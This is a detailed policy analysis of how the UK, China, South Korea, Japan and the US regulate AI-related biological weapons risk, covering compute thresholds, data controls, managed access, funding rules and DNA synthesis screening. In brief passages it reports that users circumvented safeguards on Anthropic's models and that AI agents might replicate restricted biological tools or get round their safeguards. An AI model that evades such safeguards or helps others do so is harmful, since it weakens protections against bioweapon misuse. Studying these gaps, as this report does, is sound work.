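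The committee wants targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and new offences for misusing models. It also cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who said in October that rogue actors were interested in using AI for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 already bans such weapons in Britain. Like Section 175 of the US criminal code, it punishes the person who seeks a weapon but places no duty on the developer of a model that helped.

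### The AI Biosecurity Lab

For now, Britain is funding work on biological risk rather than regulating it. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use frontier models to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government and OpenAI are each contributing £100 million, and Anthropic up to £100 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

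The companies' share consists mostly of computing power, credits for using their models, technical support and access to restricted models. It is useful for research, but the lab could not spend it on laboratory staff or equipment. The lab will also depend on two developers whose products contribute to the risk. This would be a serious conflict of interest for a regulator, but it matters less for a research body, provided that ministers don't start treating the lab as the country's check on those companies. The announcement does not give the lab power to inspect a model or block a release.

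### China's laws on biology and on AI

China has more binding rules in this area than Britain, but its rules on biological weapons do not mention AI models, and its binding rules on AI models do not require a biological test.

| Text | Date | Does it bind developers? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law | In force 15 April 2021 | Yes, if they carry out biotechnology work | Biological weapons, laboratories and risky biotechnology |
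| Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force 15 August 2023 | Yes, if they serve the public in mainland China | Content, data, security assessment and registration |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force 1 January 2026 | No; it sets tasks for the state | Support for AI, with stronger risk monitoring and safety regulation |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Published September 2025 | No; it is advice | A broad list of AI risks, including biological weapons |

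Article 61 of China's Biosecurity Law forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire or use biological weapons, or to help others get them. The law also sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only an organisation legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and it must first obtain approval or file a record with the authorities. Anyone who carries out prohibited research can be fined between 1 million and 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). If the illegal income exceeds 1 million yuan, the fine can instead be 10 to 20 times that income.

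Some AI work might fall under these rules. The law defines biotechnology research and development as using scientific and engineering principles to understand, modify, synthesise or use organisms. It does not settle whether training an AI model counts. Training one to redesign viruses arguably does, even if the company has no laboratory. A general-purpose chatbot probably falls outside the definition, although it might help someone else do such work.

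In October 2025, the standing committee of China's national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to cover AI safety for the first time. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety regulation. Like the American taskings, the article directs the government and places no obligations on developers, but Chinese regulators can cite it when they write binding rules for developers.

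### Registration and open-weight models in China

The Interim Measures contain China's closest equivalent to a pre-release check. A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can warn it, order it to correct the problem or suspend the service.

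A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to do the assessment. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants its registration accepted has good reason to follow it. The standard lists 31 risks, mainly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. Biological weapons are not listed separately, though instructions for making them would probably fall under a heading such as national security or other illegal content.

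The method suits political content better than biology. In one part of the assessment, the company asks the model at least 300 questions it should refuse and checks that it refuses at least 95% of them. A model could therefore answer 15 of 300 and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but a single good answer could matter to someone building a biological weapon, and a refusal test doesn't measure how much that answer would help.

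China's most direct statement about AI and biological weapons is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in September 2024. Version 2.0 warns that extremists could use models to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that existing controls on such knowledge could weaken. The framework advises developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training, but it sets no threshold, specifies no test and carries no penalty.

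Publishing an open-weight model does not appear to require registration by itself. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude companies that develop a model without offering it to that public. A Chinese company that runs the model as a public chatbot has to register the service, but the measures do not cover someone abroad who downloads the weights. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, so this gap affects every other country.

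China could close part of the gap fairly quickly because it already has a compulsory procedure, a regulator and companies used to submitting assessments. Officials could add biological questions to the standard without waiting for a new law. To cover open-weight models, they would also have to change the trigger for assessment from offering a service to publishing the weights.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

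South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The government's enforcement decree limits these duties to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, but its developer would have no duties under Article 32 in South Korea. Because of the other two conditions, a developer whose system exceeds the threshold could still argue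 that the article does not apply.

The Act does not name biological weapons, but a developer that took Article 32 seriously would have to consider them, because a model that helped cause an epidemic would threaten people's lives. The article does not specify a biological test or a level of risk that would stop a release. The ministry can publish detailed methods for complying, so it could ask for a standard biological assessment without new legislation. The Act has no general exemption for open-weight models.

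If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents or send investigators, and then order the company to stop or correct the breach. A company that skips its risk assessment can be fined only if it disobeys such an order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. California's maximum for a single violation is roughly 50 times as much.

The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, except in serious cases such as those involving deaths, so ordinary enforcement will not begin before late January 2027. The delay gives companies time to learn the new rules, and the government wanted to avoid discouraging a young industry. Because of the delay, nobody yet knows how strictly the ministry will interpret Article 32.

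South Korea opened an AI safety institute inside a public research centre in November 2024, and the Act gives the institute a legal basis. The institute studies and evaluates risks, while the ministry holds the legal powers. If the two work closely together, South Korea could have the combination of risk evaluation and legal powers that Britain lacks, though the penalty for disobeying the ministry's orders would need to be larger.

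### Japan's reliance on cooperation

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law on 28 May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage research and wider use of AI. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national plan.

Article 7 requires businesses using AI to cooperate with government measures, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and can respond with guidance, advice and information. The law does not empower it to order a biological test, see an unreleased model or stop a release.

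Government requests can still influence companies, especially Japanese ones that value good relations with ministries. Foreign developers may feel less pressure. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from generating sexualised images of people without their consent, and a minister said the government would consider legal measures if things did not improve. Those measures would have had to come from other laws. For biological weapons, these would include a 1982 law that implements the Biological Weapons Convention and a strict licensing system for dangerous pathogens, both of which apply to people and laboratories.

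Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, publishes voluntary guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. The institute lacks Britain's record of testing frontier models before release, so Japan has fewer options if a developer declines to cooperate. The argument for Japan's approach is that it can wait to see which rules work elsewhere. That is reasonable for many uses of AI, but it gives little protection against harms so severe that a country needs to prevent them rather than learn from them afterwards.

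### The international network of institutes

Britain, South Korea and Japan belong to a network of AI institutes, along with the United States, the EU and several other governments. China is not a member. The network began work in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute.

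Shared methods would let a developer run one good biological evaluation for several governments, and would make it harder to choose a flattering baseline. But the network has no authority over companies or its own members, and it has not agreed on how much biological risk is too much. Its joint testing exercise in 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Biological tests are harder to share, because governments may not want to show one another their most revealing questions.

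Before the network started work, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed developing it into an international agency. The agency would build on the institutes' joint evaluations, then check whether countries were enforcing common safeguards, and eventually inspect data centres. Countries that refused could not import the most advanced AI chips, which would give the agency leverage that the Biological Weapons Convention has never had.

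The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need huge numbers of chips. Belfield acknowledges that the case weakens if better algorithms reduce that need. The case is also weaker for biology than for AI in general, because once a capable model's weights are public, people can run the model with far fewer chips than its developer used to train it.

The British government is now trying a broader forum, the G20. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a compact on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His principles include control and independent verification of how companies develop AI. The G20 has the advantage of including China as well as the United States, the EU, South Korea and Japan. But its leaders do not meet until November 2027, and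 Burnham has said the world cannot wait that long. G20 agreements also do not bind companies until each government passes its own rules.

### The United States, China and open models

Any agreement on open-weight models needs China and the United States, since most leading developers are in those two countries. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated, using outside data, that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If a closed model became able to give serious help with a biological weapon, governments might have less than a year to reach an agreement before people could download a similarly capable model.

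Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that the United States and China have a common interest in addressing these risks. Terrorists could use an open model against either country, and an epidemic would not stop at a border. Goldsmith proposes that the United States build a better intelligence system for spotting dangerous work with open biological models, and that it not rule out exchanging information with China. Goldsmith also proposes that countries agree on standards for screening the private development of harmful biological agents, with China invited to take part.

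US select-agent rules already make it a crime to knowingly hold smallpox without registration, so Goldsmith overstates one part of the problem when he suggests that US commercial laboratories could be sent smallpox to develop under the current system. His broader complaint about inconsistent standards is sounder, particularly for agents not on any list.

Neither proposal would place a duty on the developer of an open-weight model. Shared intelligence would be used mostly after publication, which is too late to recall the model. Sharing it would also be politically difficult, because each side would worry about revealing its sources.

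A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. The United States and China could each require their own developers to run a biological evaluation before publishing the weights of a frontier model. Each government could tell the other when a model crossed an agreed threshold, without sharing the test questions or the model's answers. China could add this requirement to its registration system. The United States would first have to pass a law making the evaluation mandatory, because it cannot credibly promise China that American developers will run a voluntary test.

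## Biological AI models and the limits of rules written for large models

If the United States and China each required developers to test frontier models before publishing the weights, most biological AI models would still fall outside the rule because they need much less computation than a leading chatbot. Universities build most of them, and developers often publish the code, training data or weights.

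### Where the compute thresholds fall

A common estimate of training computation (C) multiplies the number of parameters in a model (N) by the number of pieces of data it learns from (D), and then by six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Evo 2, the DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This makes Evo 2 one of the largest biological AI models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the biggest training runs in biology at around 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of what frontier models use. The table compares Evo 2 and two large protein models, ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM-100B, with three legal thresholds.

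| Threshold | Where it applies | Evo 2 | ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM-100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California, and New York from January 2027 | About 2% of the threshold | Far below |
| 10²⁵ | European Union | About 22% of the threshold | Below |
| 10²³ | Executive Order 14110, now revoked, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | About 22 times the threshold | Above |

Only the revoked order would have covered any of the three, and it required only reports to the government. Even its threshold was high for biology. While the order was in force, Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* counted just three publicly known models that appeared to exceed the threshold.

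Besides setting size thresholds, the Californian and European rules apply only to general-purpose models, and Halstead points out that some potentially risky biological tools do too few kinds of task to qualify. A company that trained a protein-design model with 10²⁶ operations could therefore argue that neither law covered it, although the developer of a chatbot with strong biological abilities could not make the same argument.

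A lower threshold would still miss some biological models unless it were low enough to cover a large part of ordinary academic research. A model with a tenth of Evo 2's parameters, trained on a tenth of the data, would use a hundredth of the computation, or about 2 × 10²² operations, and escape even the revoked rule. Some models in Epoch AI's database used only 10¹⁷ operations. Epoch AI also believes that progress in biological AI depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on computing power, so a small model trained on hazardous data could be more dangerous than a large one.

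### Many developers and few safeguards

A regulator of frontier models deals with a few large companies. By contrast, a survey cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Companies produce many of the best-known biological models, but a university group may have no lawyer, security staff or experience assessing misuse.

Safeguards are correspondingly rare. Villalobos and Atanasov's 2025 review for Epoch AI, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any documented safeguard. In Epoch AI's newer database of 1,196 models released since September 2024, 3.2% have safeguards, but more than half of those are frontier language models. Excluding frontier language models, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models. Only about one of the 17 filtered requests or outputs during use. The others relied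 mostly on further training after the main run, or on leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data.

Epoch AI's figures cover only what developers had written down, so a group that quietly limited access to its model would appear to have done nothing. Most biological models also pose little risk to guard against. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing a closer look). The other 29 received neither rating.

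More worryingly, 61.5% of the minority of tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open, according to Chan and colleagues. They found no relationship between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND says she is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, because drug companies already restrict access to many of their tools and much of their data for commercial reasons.

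About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is adapted from an existing model, and 58 of them start from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. A rule that covered a few widely used base models before release could therefore influence many later ones, but it would come too late for ESM-2, which anyone can already download.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

A law could apply to any model with a listed capability, such as predicting which mutations would help a virus escape immunity, regardless of the model's size. This would target the models of concern. But a developer may not know what a model can do until someone has tested it, whereas the number of operations can be counted before training begins.

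Biological design tools are also riskier to test than chatbots. Halstead explains that red-teamers usually check whether a chatbot will reveal something experts already know, whereas red-teaming a biological design tool may produce a new dangerous design. The only way to confirm that the design works might be to make it. Halstead therefore recommends that governments regularly review the published literature for signs of dangerous capabilities, which requires no new experiments.

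RAND is building something similar, an observatory that will track new tools, give trusted governments more detail than the public, and eventually search the web for new releases automatically. Developers will be able to estimate a model's risk by entering its characteristics into a calculator, though RAND does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate. The advisory group in the EU's proposed Biotech Act would also monitor individual models.

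A government can learn from reviews of published work which capabilities to worry about, but reviewers usually find a model after its release. To enforce rules triggered by a model's capabilities, a regulator would have to publish a list of those capabilities and require developers to declare, before release, whether their model had any of them. It could then penalise false declarations, much as tax authorities do. The list would have to be short and concrete, because many developers have no training in biosecurity and honest mistakes would be common at first.

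### Controls on training data

Many university groups can afford enough computing power to train a biological model. Data on how dangerous viruses behave is harder to get, because producing it requires laboratory work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-level scheme that would restrict a small part of that data before AI developers can obtain it.

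| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers almost all biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Identity checks |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
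| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening beforehand, with the closest monitoring |

For the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they can run their code on the data but cannot copy the data out. Hospitals and universities already use such systems for patient records. The operator could also stop researchers from exporting the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. This would avoid the problem of recalling a model after its release, which most rules on open models cannot solve.

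Data controls are also relatively easy to enforce, because the duty would fall on an identifiable laboratory that produces the data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal the committee's decision. The rules would apply to all scientists, regardless of how they were funded. No such board exists, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could begin by imposing similar conditions on the research it funds.

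The proposal has two important limits. It covers only new data, so virus sequences already in public databases would stay there. It also assumes that models need measurements of what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence, to learn the most dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels will have to change.

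Restricting data could also slow the response to an epidemic. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but this would help little unless officials acted within days, and the data would then be open to everyone.

Access controls can be compatible with good scientific practice. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that data can meet the usual standards for being findable and reusable while still carrying restrictions. A memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) argues that managed access would make it safer for the US government to open up its own biological data. Records that are harmless separately can reveal a pathogen's characteristics when combined. Access controls are becoming more urgent because a Senate bill described by the Congressional Research Service, S. 4069, would have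 NIST set standards to make biological datasets ready for AI.

### Managed access: the case of GPT-Rosalind

Under managed access, a developer keeps the model on its own computers and decides who may use it. OpenAI does this with GPT-Rosalind, a family of models specialised for the life sciences. These models answer questions in plain language and operate scientific software, so they are closer to a chatbot than to Evo 2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that, in a test on unpublished RNA sequences, the best of ten attempts at predicting what a sequence does beat more than 95% of human experts' past scores.

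OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States, and in September opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide. Applicants must show that they do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the company's guide for customers, describes two levels of access:

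- **Discovery** is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. OpenAI monitors it more strictly.
- **Research** is for frontier biological work and requires a further review. Only a limited set of organisations can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

A paid subscription does not include access to the model, and approved customers may not build it into products for outsiders. University laboratories in the United States can apply through a separate scheme.

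OpenAI can enforce these terms quickly because it runs the model and can cut off a customer. But the terms are a contract that OpenAI wrote, and no federal law requires it to vet anyone. It could relax the criteria to win more customers, and outsiders would have little way to check how carefully it reviews applications. A law could require developers to verify customers for models above a certain capability and to keep records for inspection.

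Vetting can also fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had circumvented safeguards on its models, including those meant to exclude users in certain regions. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not say they intended harm, but their success suggests that someone with worse motives could have done the same.

Managed access would be much harder for a university group, which would have to pay for servers and check applicants for as long as people wanted the model. Publishing the weights costs almost nothing. In Epoch AI's database, 3.8% of models are available only through the developer's own interface. A government that wanted more models hosted would probably have to provide the hosting.

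*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that general-purpose agents can help people choose and run biological tools, and might replicate restricted tools or circumvent their safeguards. OpenAI has released a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. These were already public, so the plugin mainly makes them easier to use, but difficulty of use has been one of the main barriers for beginners.

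### Funding conditions and the July 2026 research policy

Universities depend on public grants, so a funding condition can reach developers that the state AI laws do not. The most important recent example is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). It bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy defines this research by seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and also requires that the research be capable of causing significant harm to society. Work that might meet the definition needs a review first.

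The policy treats computer work and laboratory work differently. Suppose a university group with a federal grant trains a model and uses it to design an altered virus. The policy does not prohibit this unless an entity of concern takes part, but it applies once the group proposes to make the virus. If the work would clearly be dangerous gain-of-function research, no agency can fund it. If it might be, the university's review committee assesses the risks, and a national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation.

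Meanwhile, the group could publish its model, and another laboratory, perhaps one without federal funding, could use it to design and make something similar. The policy directs institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but it sets no test for whether a model does.

The policy has real penalties for the work it does cover. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their project meets the definition, and the national body can audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If a funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording matters under the False Claims Act,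 which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who lies to obtain federal money.

Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring them could affect later applications. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new statute. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue implementation guidance, and an earlier suspension of this research remains in place until they issue it and set up the reviews.

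The policy's main step on AI is to have the White House science office convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. It does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* observes. The November policy on buying synthetic DNA does not fill this gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, that policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on developers of biological design tools.

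Leaving computer work alone makes sense because most of it is harmless and a ban would stop useful research on vaccines. But without a new law, a government agency could add a narrower condition that requires grantees to have certain models evaluated before publishing the weights. It could use the written statements, committees and audits that the July policy already requires.

### Export controls

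The United States requires a licence to export software for DNA-writing machines to certain countries if the software can design and build working genetic elements, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Software Capable of Contributing to Biological Weapons Proliferation*. The rule implements a 2021 decision by the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate such controls, so other countries have agreed to the same restriction.

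In January 2025 the Commerce Department placed export controls on several laboratory instruments, including certain mass spectrometers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) says that biotechnology combined with AI and biological design tools could strengthen other countries' militaries. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025), the department chose these instruments partly because they are well suited to generating large, detailed datasets. In effect, the department was trying to limit the supply of training data for AI models.

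Controlling the models is harder. The Biden administration's unenforced rule on model weights, also from January 2025, applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Evo 2 would have been exempt on both grounds. Export controls could still stop a company from sending an unpublished design tool abroad.

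They can also hinder safety work. A separate set of rules covers military items, including some biological agents, and requires government authorisation for nearly any transfer of related technical data to a foreigner. Lawfare points out that this creates problems for AI evaluations, since even an informal discussion with a foreign expert could fall under the rules.

### Mandatory evaluation and the objection from open science

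Private companies fall outside funding conditions, and export controls do not apply to domestic users. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued in *AI and biosecurity* (Science, 2024) that governments should instead require an independent evaluation of certain biological models before release, regardless of who funded them. Many developers had already signed a voluntary pledge to test their models, but society does not rely on voluntary promises to ensure that laboratories handle Ebola safely. The article called the pledge necessary but insufficient because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, often lack biosecurity expertise and have no standard method to follow.

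The proposed law would cover two groups of models. The first would be models trained with a very large amount of computation, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, on very large amounts of biological data. The second would be models trained with less computation but on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

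At the suggested threshold, the first group would still be empty, since Evo 2 used only about 2% of that computation. The law would therefore apply almost entirely through the trigger based on data. This is probably the right emphasis, but the law would then depend on a clear definition of sensitive data, which the five-level scheme of 2026 is meant to provide.

A federal agency would run the evaluations and could impose safety measures, such as limiting access, "with a presumption toward openness". Evaluators could use harmless substitutes to avoid creating anything dangerous. They might test whether an automated laboratory could build a benign virus without human help, and set in advance the share of steps that would count as a warning. The article proposes adequate funding but no penalty for a developer who releases an unevaluated model, so legislators would have to add one.

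Many scientists would object that such a law would burden open science, and that small groups would suffer most from delays and paperwork. The NIH committees that control access to human genetic data give some grounds for this concern, since they can take months to answer a request and scientists have complained that some of their decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the law would cover only a narrow class of models. That reply is convincing only if the agency has enough staff to decide quickly and the definition stays narrow, and a government might widen the definition after the first scare.

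The other objection is that the law could not recall models that developers have already published. About 23% of the models in Epoch AI's newer database, or roughly 275, have open weights. People can also retrain an open model after it has passed its evaluation. The developers of the original Evo excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, but within weeks of its release other scientists had retrained it on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were benign and the work was legitimate, but it showed that evaluators need to consider what a model could do after retraining as well as what it can do when tested.

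Developers might also move abroad or already work there. In a sample of 59 publications describing biological models, 58% had at least one American author, so a US law might not have reached the others. It would have had more influence over the largest models, since 18 of the 20 largest by computation had an American author.

Evaluation is still useful because future models may be much more capable than those already in circulation. But an old open model could also become dangerous if someone retrained it on new, sensitive data. Testing the original before release would not prevent that, so data controls are needed as well. A government could start by evaluating models trained on restricted data inside a secure environment. There would be few of them, the regulator would know who was building each one, and the weights could stay in that environment until the evaluation was finished.

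## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A developer cannot recall an open biological model, but anyone who wants to use a harmful design still has to obtain the physical DNA. Most laboratories buy their DNA by sending a sequence online to a supplier, which makes the DNA or RNA and ships it. Synthesis screening means checking the sequence and the customer before producing the order. The US federal government has gone further with screening than with any other measure against AI-assisted biological weapons.

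Suppliers of synthetic DNA are businesses with addresses, order records and customers to lose, so a regulator can identify them. Screening also works regardless of who designed the sequence, and nobody has to work out whether it was a chatbot, a protein-design tool or a person. Unusually, the industry has mostly supported binding rules. Hopkins counts 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Many of the 18 were reports, letters and bills that never passed, so the count is better evidence of interest than of regulation.

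Screening also has limits that no rule can remove. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, because they would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

### How suppliers began screening voluntarily

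In 2002 scientists at a New York university made poliovirus using its published sequence and commercially available DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a few suppliers had started to check orders against the genomes of dangerous agents by the mid-2000s, but many others had not. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to have a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped make the fragment as harmless as possible.

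Suppliers disagreed about how thorough screening should be. In 2009 two of the largest proposed an automatic check against a fixed list of sequences, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics said it was less effective than the screening many companies already did, and the two suppliers dropped the proposal within months. That November, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol.

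The US health department issued its first screening guidance in 2010. Officials made it voluntary because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need to build a regulator. By 2015 voluntary compliance was widespread, according to a study that Epstein and colleagues cite. The study also suggested that the government require scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. A federal advisory board had recommended much the same in 2006, but the government did not adopt the idea until 2023.

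Voluntary screening has not been enough, mainly because of its cost. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen steadily, while the experts who investigate suspicious orders have remained expensive. Screening therefore takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs, and a company that skips it can charge less.

### From attestation to verification

The first binding condition came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024 and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had 180 days to require funding recipients to buy from compliant suppliers, according to the Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. The Department of Energy, for example, wrote a new contract clause and sent it to its contracting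 officers that November in *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The first of its six steps, as reproduced by the supplier Biosynthesis, was to attest to compliance, either on a public website or directly to the customer and the funding agency. The attestation could be as short as Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, in which the company takes a few sentences to "self-attest" that it complies and promise to update the statement if anything changes. Customers could not tell from it how well the company's screening worked.

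President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which left the framework's legal standing in doubt. The framework's first stage was due to take effect on 26 April. Nine days later, he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order sought to extend screening to research without federal funding and called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, wording that the engineering-biology consortium EBRC (2025) strongly supported.

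America's AI Action Plan repeated the demand for enforcement that July, but OSTP missed its August deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) kept a notice on its website, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, saying that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Suppliers had no way of knowing what the new standard would be.

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026. The table compares it with the 2024 framework, using details from *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, NTI and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Nucleotides are the individual letters of DNA or RNA.

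| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders covered | 200 nucleotides or more, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides or more |
| What screeners look for | Agents on federal control lists; from October 2026, other harmful sequences too | Sequences identified by a list and an algorithm that NIST maintains |
| Evidence of compliance | The supplier's own statement | NIST verifies the screeners, and the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers |
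| Machines that write DNA | Conditions on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report them directly to federal authorities |

The most important change is that NSTM-6 requires NIST to test the screening software. Under the framework, a supplier with poor software could honestly attest that it screened its orders.

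### How NSTM-6 handles an order

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant wants a 900-nucleotide gene for vaccine research. It first has to choose an "Adherent Supplier" from a public list, which the health department maintains with the Department of Agriculture. If the laboratory buys through a reseller, the reseller and the manufacturer can meet the requirements jointly.

A supplier that receives an order for a gene longer than 50 nucleotides must submit it to a screener that NIST has verified. The screener checks whether any part of the gene matches a "sequence of concern", meaning a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The supplier must also verify the customer, because a sequence that is routine for a vaccine laboratory could be alarming in an order from a stranger with no laboratory.

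If the screener flags the gene, it reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier also investigates, and must report any concern it cannot resolve. A flagged order may be legitimate, since vaccine researchers often need pieces of the virus they are trying to stop. Earlier rules largely left suppliers to decide when to call the authorities, which many found hard because customers expect confidentiality. NIST will now set standard deadlines and procedures for reporting.

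The supplier must then keep its screening records and its correspondence with the customer for at least eight years. That period dates from the 2010 guidance, and Epstein and colleagues explain that the health department chose it to match the time limit for prosecuting someone who possesses a biological agent without a peaceful reason. Investigators who trace an attack to a piece of DNA several years later should still be able to find out who ordered it.

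The laboratory could instead buy a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site, but that too would have to come from an approved supplier. A verified screener would have to authorise each job before the machine would run it. The policy permits limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

### What happens after a breach

The laboratory might instead buy the gene from a cheaper supplier that is not on the list. Like the July 2026 research policy, NSTM-6 ties compliance to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act. If the university knew that the purchase broke the rules and still claimed its grant money as though it had complied, the government could sue it under the Act. An honest mistake should not lead to a suit, because the Act requires knowledge or at least recklessness.

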